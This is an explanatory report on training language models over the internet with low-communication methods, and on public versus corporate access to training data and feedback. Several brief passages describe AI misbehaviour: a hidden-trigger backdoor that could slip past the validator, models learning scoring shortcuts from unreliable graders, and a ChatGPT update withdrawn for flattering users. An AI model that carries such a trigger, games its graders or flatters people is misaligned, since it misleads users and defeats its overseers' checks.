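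A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the speed between servers. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 by the standard method over such connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, and a gradient needs 32 bits for each. Every machine has to send its own gradient and receive the average, so the data crosses its connection twice:

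2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, that makes about 235,000 steps:

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This is communication time alone. Adding more machines would not shorten it, because each would still have to send and receive a full gradient at every step. A project that could tolerate ten minutes of communication per step could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters this way.

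Another option is to let each machine send its gradient as soon as it finishes, without waiting for the rest. Slow machines then don't delay the others, but their gradients are computed from weights that the others have since changed. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that the accuracy of large models falls quickly once gradients are more than a few steps out of date. The methods that have worked best over the internet either make machines wait for each other only rarely, or have them exchange something that goes out of date more slowly than a gradient.

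### Exchanging results less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). All the nodes start with the same weights. Each one trains its own copy on its own text for a fixed number of steps, then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The nodes average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin another round.

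The DiLoCo paper found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would leave about 470 exchanges of eight days each, or a little over ten years of communication.

The loss comes from nodes moving apart while they work alone. Each one improves its copy in a slightly different direction, and averaging the results isn't as good as having trained together. The penalty grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect again, a network of N nodes needs this many times as much computing as a single cluster to reach the same quality:

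1.5^(log₈ N)

That gives 2.25 times for 64 nodes and about 6 times for 10,000. Epoch AI calls the second figure naive because it extends a measurement on eight nodes to a network more than a thousand times larger. If the estimate for 10,000 nodes is roughly right, 10,000 volunteers who together matched a data centre's computing power would still train a noticeably weaker model in the same time.

### Sending much less each time

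Nodes can also shrink their messages by rounding each number to fewer bits or leaving most of the numbers out. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and rounded each number to 8 bits. Covenant-72B used a newer method, SparseLoCo, which rounds numbers and also leaves most of them out.

A SparseLoCo node divides its list of weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. For each one it uses 12 bits to give the position, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 places, and 2 bits for a very rough value. The saving for one block is:

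all changes at full precision: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

SparseLoCo: 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Discarding more than 98 per cent of the changes would probably ruin the training, so each node stores the ones it does not send. In the next round, it adds 95 per cent of the stored amount to its new changes before picking the largest to send. Small changes that persist are therefore sent late rather than lost. For example, if a weight needs to rise by 0.1 every round, which is too little to be picked, the stored change grows to 0.195 in the second round and 0.285 in the third, and keeps growing until it is large enough to send.

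Covenant-72B's nodes trained alone for 30 steps at a time, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged results for about 8, so they were computing 82 per cent of the time, although that model was only a seventh of the size.

*Covenant-72B* reports the 70 seconds for nodes limited to uploading at 110 megabits per second and downloading at 500, but those speeds look too low. By the arithmetic above, one message for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Each node also has to download every other node's message, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second with 20 participants. The reported time roughly fits if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make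 them eight times higher. In that case, participants needed much faster connections than most homes have. The downloads also grow with the number of participants, so this version of the method would be hard to scale to thousands of them.

### Splitting the model between machines

With SparseLoCo or DiLoCo, each participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that meant a server with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are among the most powerful data-centre processors. Such a server is not home equipment, although TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes the contributors as using "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections".

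Pluralis got around the memory problem by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. A language model passes text through its layers in order, and each layer adjusts the numbers that represent every token. Pluralis divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages, with six layers in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. A coordinating program sends a passage of text to a machine that holds the first stage, collects the result and sends it to one that holds the second. At the last stage, a machine compares the model's predictions with the real text. The program then goes back through the same machines in reverse order so that each can calculate the gradient for its own layers. Several machines hold each stage and work on different passages at once, and the faster ones receive more passages.

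The machines have to pass on a lot of data. A 4,096-token passage, with 5,120 32-bit numbers per token, comes to 671 megabits. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three seconds, whereas a typical contributor's machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for its calculations.

Pluralis reduced this traffic a hundredfold by restricting the model. Each layer can adjust a token's numbers only by mixing about 51 fixed patterns. For each token, the sender can then transmit one amount per pattern instead of 5,120 numbers, and the receiver can rebuild the originals exactly. The restriction makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

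Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their weights in sync. In an earlier run, Pluralis had them exchange compressed gradients, but a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, so all the machines had to wait at every step. Weights change slowly, so an average of them is still useful if it arrives a few steps late. For Pluralis-8B, the machines therefore averaged one-twentieth of their weights every 20 steps while training continued, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

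Splitting a model by layers should become easier as models grow. If the layers become twice as wide, the machines send twice as many numbers but do four times as much arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating. However, a larger model also needs more stages unless the machines have more memory, and each stage adds another trip across the internet.

Pluralis's contributors with the slowest response times processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the quickest, while bandwidth beyond the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Part of that gap probably comes from hardware rather than delay, since the more distant machines tended to have slower graphics cards.

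### What four runs produced

The table compares the main pre-training runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The compute figures for Nous Research's Consilience and for Covenant-72B are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
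| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Who could join | approved participants | approved participants | anyone with suitable hardware | anyone with suitable hardware |
| Outside participants | up to 14 nodes at once | – | up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | about 60 nodes at once, 330 in all |
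| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | – | at least 8 B200s | one graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Efficiency | computing 82% of the time | – | computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of a data centre's output per unit of computing power |
| MMLU score | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | – |

Covenant-72B is by far the strongest of these models. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which got 65.6, and it used a little over half as much training compute. But LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the seven tests in the comparison, and the two models were trained on different text. The paper *Covenant-72B* attributes the differences mainly to data and training recipes. So the result is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a model of normal quality for its size, but it doesn't measure how much the compression reduced quality. Renting the computing for the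 same run would cost roughly a million dollars at the prices used earlier.

More computing did not always give a better model. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Covenant's developers tested did no better than guessing on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of computing. Epoch AI sees this as a sign that the losses from low-communication training are modest, but one comparison between models with different training data is weak evidence.

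The 63 per cent figure for Pluralis-8B measures speed. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. To judge quality, Avraham and colleagues compared the model's loss with that of a reference model trained on one cluster, which did slightly better. Because the reference used the same restricted layers and occasional averaging, the comparison shows that training on unreliable, scattered machines did little harm, but it doesn't measure any harm from the restriction and averaging themselves.

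Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. It admitted only about 60 outside machines at a time, so of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join over the run, 208 got in, typically after hours of repeated requests. A new machine then had to spend roughly seven hours catching up before its work counted towards the shared weights. The last stage was the slowest. Pluralis could have put more of its own machines there, but decided against it because extra copies of the stage would have drifted further apart and slowed the learning more than the added speed would have helped.

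The company also supplied much of the hardware, and the machines it ran at the two ends of the model alone made up about 30 per cent of the total computing power. Only the company's machines calculated averages, because a contributor who left partway through could spoil the result for everyone. In separate tests on a smaller model, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines completed the averaging.

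Specialists disagree about how serious these practical problems are. Epoch AI thinks that mixed hardware, unreliable machines and untrusted participants take a lot of engineering but will not prevent large runs. Luo and colleagues, most of them at American universities, consider mixed hardware and unreliable networks unsolved at the scale that widely shared training would need. Many university clusters, for example, sit behind firewalls that block incoming connections, and machines that use different number formats can introduce unnoticed errors. The researchers propose having each site connect only outwards, to a central cloud server, but they have tested this only on models of up to a billion parameters. The Pluralis run gives more support to Epoch AI's view, since it kept going through 669 arrivals and 607 departures, although a company's machines filled all the critical roles.

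### Post-training with INTELLECT-2

Post-training on graded tasks is easier to spread across many computers because each one can generate its attempts separately, much as volunteers' computers played Leela Chess Zero's games. The computers can also use model weights that are a few steps old.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group of machines used the scored attempts to update the weights and sent out new versions. If every attempt at a problem got the same score, the system discarded them all because it had no better attempt to reinforce. This meant generating many more attempts, but that was the part scattered machines could do. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much computing as the machines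 doing the training.

Post-training is a more promising use for scattered machines than pre-training, particularly as it takes up more of developers' effort. But it needs a strong pre-trained model, which someone else has to supply. Prime Intellect post-trained its larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### How a run checks and pays strangers

SETI@home could send the same job to two computers and compare the answers. Repeating all the work in a training run would double the computation, so the Covenant-72B project used a lighter check called Gauntlet, which tests whether a participant's update improves the model.

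A program called the validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's update. A useful update lowers the loss. The validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking, much like a chess rating, so that one lucky or unlucky result has little effect. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

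A participant might cheat by copying someone else's update instead of training. To guard against this, Gauntlet assigns each participant specific text to train on. An update from someone who did the training should improve the model more on the assigned text than on other text. If it improves the model more on other text, the participant gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales down unusually large updates so that no single participant can dominate the average.

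On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet used the updates from about 17 of them. The surplus participants could quickly replace anyone who left. Participation was still hard to plan for, and about midway through the run the developers had to lengthen their training schedule because fewer people had taken part than they needed.

Gauntlet is well suited to catching contributors who skip work, copy others or run broken machines. Deliberate sabotage, such as training the model to respond to a rare phrase, would be harder to detect, because a malicious update could still lower the loss on small samples of ordinary text.

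Before a machine could join the run, Pluralis's admission server tested its memory and connection speed and confirmed that it was running an unmodified copy of the software. Each admitted machine received a signed digital pass that it had to renew regularly, so the company could remove a participant by refusing to renew it. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless because anyone could apply without being vetted personally, but one company still controlled admission.

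Covenant's participants earned cryptocurrency. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts many AI projects, called subnets, and rewards the people who contribute to them. Bittensor issues new tokens to the subnets, and trading in a subnet's own token changes how much that subnet receives. Paying in tokens can attract people with expensive servers, as Bitcoin attracted miners, without anyone having to raise the money in advance. But the value of the pay rises and falls with the market and also depends on whoever runs the network.

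### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, weeks after publishing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said the network's promise that nobody controls it was "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly approve upgrades to Bittensor, but Dare claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he chose. He also accused Steeves of cutting off new tokens to Covenant's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, and selling tokens to put pressure on it.

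Steeves denied most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to cut off new tokens. He also said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, and described the posts as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

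Bittensor's main token fell by 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement. TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor for its community, reported that Dare had sold about $10 million of subnet tokens within hours of the announcement, and that many in the community saw his departure as a way to cash out. The sale is a reason to be wary of Dare's account, but it doesn't change who controls the upgrades.

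The published statements do not settle that question. Even by Steeves's account, an early investor's ordinary sales changed the number of new tokens that Covenant's subnets received. Strangers could join the run without permission, but the project depended heavily on a few large token holders for its income and on a few individuals for its future. Open Mind Common Sense and Mindpixel had been similarly vulnerable, with much less money at stake. Dare said that his team would continue its work outside Bittensor.

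### Will internet training catch up?

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly twentyfold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, the gap would shrink about fourfold each year, and internet training would catch up around mid-2031.

Communication will probably not be what stops it. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times larger over the same connections by rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the changes. Sending data while the machines continued to compute would have allowed another doubling. A model 16 times larger should also train on about 16 times as much text, which takes 256 times as much computing:

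6 × 10^22 × 256 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the computing used for Grok 4, and it relies on only a few of the known techniques. Epoch AI therefore expects that training over the internet could work at frontier scale, though no large run has yet combined most of the techniques.

The supply of computers is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimated from its comparison with Folding@home and Bitcoin that future internet runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as the largest so far. It says they could therefore keep growing at the current rate of twentyfold a year for three to six years, but that seems too long, because they would reach 50 times the present size in about 1.3 years and 5,000 times in about 2.8. After 2.8 years, the frontier would have grown nearly a hundredfold at its own rate, and the largest internet run would still have only about a twentieth of its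 computing. Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training won't catch up this decade therefore seems sound, and if anything its figures support a more pessimistic forecast.

The 2026 runs were also well below the trend. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used about a tenth as much. Two runs are not enough to show that growth has slowed, especially as Pluralis chose small machines for its test. But growing twentyfold a year was much easier when the runs were tiny.

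Training over the internet could still matter even if it continues to trail training by large companies. In *Import AI 439*, Jack Clark called it a "political technology" because it would let universities, governments and independent groups pool their computers in a field that about five companies dominate. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies. Linking modest clusters owned by several universities is probably more realistic than recruiting thousands of home users, because the universities would have fewer nodes, better connections and partners they already trust.

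Large companies can use the same methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version Google developed for its own data centres. In simulations of training across eight data centres, it reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. When the simulated hardware failed often, the system still did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for standard training. Google also used it to train a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than standard methods could have over the same links. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for standard training.

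Google's version can also mix older and newer chips and use idle ones wherever they are. Volunteer projects hoped for the same savings, but Google already owns the chips, has fast links between its sites and doesn't need to check strangers' work or pay them. Better methods like these will make larger public training runs possible, but they are unlikely to reduce the companies' lead.

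## Public data and the data that companies hold

Public projects and companies have had fairly equal access to training text because both usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive that has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of the archive supplied more than 80 per cent of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's first LLaMA models. Access has become less equal since those models were trained, because many websites now refuse crawlers or charge for access, and developers increasingly train on material that was never on the web.

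### From a web page to a training token

A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves each page's raw code, much of which is menus, adverts and layout. To get training text, developers first extract the sentences and identify their language. They then use simple rules to remove pages that look like spam, such as those with hardly any punctuation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes testing more than fifty such rules and keeping only a few. Developers also remove duplicates, because hundreds of sites may carry the same press release.

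The next step is to select for quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated the educational value of about half a million passages on a scale of 0 to 5. The dataset's makers trained a much smaller program to predict those scores, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the text that scored at least 3, less than a tenth of the total.

Companies often treat such recipes as trade secrets, but public datasets have become very good. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of the same design on different datasets and averaged each model's scores on eleven tests. After a trillion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 60 per cent. The average was 64 per cent with DCLM, a dataset from a large group of university and company researchers, and 67 per cent with Nemotron-CC-HQ, released free by Nvidia. The model trained on Nvidia's dataset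 was about as good as SmolLM2-1.7B, which used eleven times as much computing. The two models differ in other ways, so better data may not explain the whole difference in computing, but a small project clearly gains a lot from a well-filtered dataset.

### The main open datasets

EleutherAI's volunteers assembled the Pile from 22 sources in 2020, and for several years it was the standard dataset for open models. It included many copyrighted books. DCLM filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl down to 3.8 trillion, using a program that favoured text resembling good answers to questions. Other datasets aim to avoid copyright problems, including Common Corpus, led by the French company Pleias, and the Common Pile, made by EleutherAI and its partners. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines openly licensed text, government documents and text generated by language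 models.

| Dataset | Year | Approximate size in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 300 billion | web pages, papers, code and books, some of them pirated |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | filtered web pages, in English |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | filtered web pages, in English |
| Common Corpus | 2024 | 2 trillion | openly licensed and out-of-copyright text in many languages |
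| Common Pile | 2025 | 460 billion after filtering | openly licensed and out-of-copyright text, mainly in English |
| MixtureVitae | 2025 | 211 billion | openly licensed, government and machine-written text |

FineWeb alone has as many tokens as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, and thirty times as many as Pluralis-8B was trained on. Public projects that are willing to use ordinary web text have far more of it than they have the computing power to train on.

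### Whether openly licensed text is enough

Most of the text in FineWeb and DCLM is under copyright, and few of the people who wrote it agreed to its use in training. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can perform when trained without such text. They accepted a source only if it was out of copyright or its owner had licensed it for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. They left out collections where somebody other than the owner might have attached the licence and avoided text generated by language models.

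The 30 sources totalled 7.6 terabytes, but 63 per cent was computer code and 13 per cent was patents. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. Openly licensed web pages supplied only 58 gigabytes of the filtered text, although Kandpal and colleagues had searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for them. To create a trillion-token mixture, they repeated the best sources six times and used only a quarter of the patents. One collection of research papers made up 27 per cent of the mixture.

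They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on one pass through the trillion-token mixture and Comma v0.1-2T on two. The table compares them with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text, and with Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had a larger training budget. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity. In HumanEval, a model writes short computer programs and succeeds if any of its ten attempts works.

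| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
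| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

The Comma models match their rivals on average. They do well on academic knowledge and programming but are 10 to 15 points behind on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Common Pile has little of the text that helps most on this test, such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports. People who write about their hobbies seldom attach an open licence. Much of what the Comma models lack is therefore the everyday knowledge that Open Mind Common Sense once asked volunteers to type in.

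The comparison somewhat favours the Comma models, because most of their rivals date from 2023 and web filtering has improved a lot since then. Nezhurina and colleagues also tested newer datasets. After training on 300 billion tokens, their model averaged 57 per cent with FineWeb-Edu, 50 with the Comma mixture and 47 with the English part of Common Corpus. The seven-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and the Comma mixture is large, since extending the FineWeb-Edu training to a trillion tokens raised the score by only about three points.

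MixtureVitae came within a point of FineWeb-Edu, at 56 per cent, but most of its gains came from two tests on which practice with exam-like questions helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 64 to 59. MixtureVitae is also less clearly free of legal risk. Its machine-written text comes from openly licensed models that may have been trained on unlicensed text, and Kandpal and colleagues consider it unsettled whether anyone can freely license such output.

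Openly licensed text is also scarce. To train on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did, a project would have to go through the filtered Common Pile about 33 times, far beyond the point where repetition stops helping much. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. For now, a project that uses only openly licensed text can build a respectable small model but would struggle to find enough text to train a large one.

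### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages, but compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used an internet archive to track the robots.txt files of about 14,000 sites from 2016 to April 2024. The sample, drawn from three widely used datasets, combined the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text with 10,000 chosen at random.

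In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in these datasets came from sites that completely barred at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent, and for the largest sources it had risen from under 3 per cent to 20 to 33 per cent. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt. The sites' terms of service were much stricter, restricting crawling for about 45 per cent of the tokens in one dataset, but most crawlers ignore them.

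The rush to block AI crawlers has since slowed, according to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), and a small but growing number of sites explicitly invite them. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6 per cent blocked GPTBot and 9.5 per cent blocked CCBot. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked GPTBot.

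More reliable news sites were also more likely to block AI crawlers. Of the outlets that a media-rating site classes as highly factual, 55 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with only 4 per cent of those it rates lowest. The highly factual outlets' share of the text in FineWeb fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 part to 0.26 per cent in the 2025 part. But the share of FineWeb good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose slightly, so the web text available to public projects has not become worse overall.

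Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting these wishes. They removed every page of FineWeb-Edu whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if CCBot had copied the page years earlier with permission. The removed pages held 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 per cent and the other averaged 42.8 per cent.

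The reduced dataset's small advantage comes from a single test, and without that test the full dataset leads by 0.3 points. Removing another 1,158 news sites made almost no difference either, probably because other sites repeat the news. The models did lose some medical knowledge because several large medical publishers block crawlers. The experiment shows that the remaining text is about as good as before, but not whether a much larger run would have enough of it, because neither run came close to using up its dataset.

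The Swiss AI Initiative applied the same rule to Apertus and still had enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

Blocking affects public projects more than these averages suggest. Among the largest sources that Longpre and colleagues studied in one dataset, sites supplying 13.3 per cent of the tokens barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Sites supplying only 1 per cent barred Google's search crawler, because few sites are willing to disappear from Google. A site that bars CCBot also shuts out every university and volunteer group that relies on Common Crawl, whether or not the owner means to.

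### Licences and lawsuits

Some owners block crawlers so that they can sell access. Researchers had copied Reddit's discussions free of charge for years before the company began charging heavy users in 2023. When Reddit prepared to sell shares in February 2024, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million, mostly lasting two to three years. Reuters reported that Google's licence alone cost about $60 million a year. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies. They attribute this to licensing agreements.

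Few public projects could pay such prices. Even if a fully open project had enough money, a publisher that sells access to its archive would be unlikely to let the project give the archive away.

Companies that took copyrighted text without paying have faced large claims, and some could afford them. In July 2026 a US judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for more than 482,000 pirated books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing every two weeks in the third quarter of that year. The company kept its models. An earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful, and the problem was that Anthropic got them from pirate websites.

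That ruling gives much less protection to a project that publishes its data, because the right to train on a text does not include the right to redistribute it. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a 154-billion-token collection of openly licensed German text, treats republishing web pages without consent as copyright infringement. An open licence on a dataset does not solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues note that FineWeb's licence covers the collection but not the documents in it.

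The history of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, shows the difference. EleutherAI included it in the Pile, where anyone could look up a particular title. The Pile's host removed it in 2023 because rights holders complained, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Common Pile as its replacement. Meta trained three generations of Llama on the same books, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). It named Books3 in its paper on the first LLaMA, and authors sued in July 2023. When Meta released Llama 2 that month, it disclosed only that the training text came from publicly available sources. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on the training, mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their sales.

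A non-profit could hardly have taken the same risk. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work whose owner registered it in time. For 200,000 books:

200,000 × $750 = $150 million

LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, reduced the risk by publishing links to images instead of copies. Its 2022 dataset, LAION-5B, listed 5.85 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it. A photographer sued LAION for downloading his picture when it compiled an earlier dataset, but a Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that an exception for scientific research covered the copying.

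Because LAION-5B was public, researchers at Stanford could inspect it, and in December 2023 they found more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. Company datasets collected from the web may well have contained such images too, but outsiders could not check them.

### What companies learn from their users

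*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. These conversations show developers what people want and where a model disappoints them, for example when a user rephrases a question, corrects an answer or gives up. Developers can turn the failures into new training tasks, or train a second model to predict which answers people will like and use its scores as rewards. If the product improves, it attracts more users and therefore more conversations.

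The makers of Cursor, a program for writing code, described a direct version of this loop in September 2025. Their model that suggests edits as a programmer types was handling over 400 million requests a day. Training rewards the model when a programmer accepts a suggestion and penalises it when they reject one. The developers could release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next training step within about two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

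A public project misses most of this information even if its model is popular. Someone who downloads Olmo and runs it on their own computer sends nothing back to Ai2. This privacy is a good reason to choose such a model, but it means the developers have to guess what went wrong.

It is unclear how much this loop contributes to general ability. Companies do not publish the figures, and many business contracts forbid training on customers' data. DeepSeek came close to the leading models around the end of 2024 with a tiny fraction of the number of users ChatGPT had. User feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively, and said that rewards based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users can check an edit to their own code more easily than a medical answer.

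### Experts and graded tasks

For harder subjects, developers pay people who know the answers. In 2022 this was still fairly cheap. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the written examples covered about 13,000 prompts. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

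Costs rose quickly after that. Meta collected 1.4 million judgments of which of two answers was better for Llama 2 in 2023, and Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, estimated the model's post-training cost at $10 million to $20 million. As models improved, ordinary contractors could no longer spot their mistakes, and companies began hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, a firm that recruits such experts for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour.

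Companies also buy environments for post-training. An environment gives the model a setting, tools and a task, and includes a program that scores the result. One might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus tests that pass only if the model fixes it. Another might imitate an office program in which the model has to find an invoice and correct it. The scoring has to be reliable, because the model will otherwise learn shortcuts that score well without completing the task.

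The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. People in the business told Epoch AI that a single task typically cost between $200 and $2,000. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Companies usually keep the tasks they buy private, partly because rivals could train on them too.

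### What volunteers have contributed

In early 2023 LAION tried to replace the paid contractors with volunteers. On its OpenAssistant website, people wrote questions, answered other people's questions as an ideal assistant would, and rated the answers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 12 each, and supplied 461,292 quality ratings. The work suited peer production because each message took a few minutes and other volunteers could check it. But the volunteers were not very varied. Among those who answered a survey, nearly nine in ten were men and the median age was 26.

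The OpenAssistant data proved useful. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples in 24 hours on one processor. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to a small set of questions almost as highly as ChatGPT's. Style affects scores on this kind of test more than knowledge does, as the cheap chatbots of 2023 had shown. Still, the volunteers had gathered about as much material as OpenAI's contractors had written for InstructGPT a year or so earlier. By the time the organisers closed the site in October 2023, the companies were already paying for much more.

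WildChat replaced the companies' records of real conversations, on a small scale. Researchers at Ai2 and several universities offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversation. Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations, with about 2.5 million exchanges, from around 200,000 people. At the rate of July 2025, ChatGPT received that many messages in about a minute and a half:

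18 billion ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 30,000 messages a second

2.5 million ÷ 30,000 ≈ 84 seconds

Ai2 has used some of the conversations to train its own models. The questions come from real people, but the answers come from OpenAI's models, so training on the data cannot easily make a model better than those models. Anyone who wanted to repeat the collection would also have to pay for the access.

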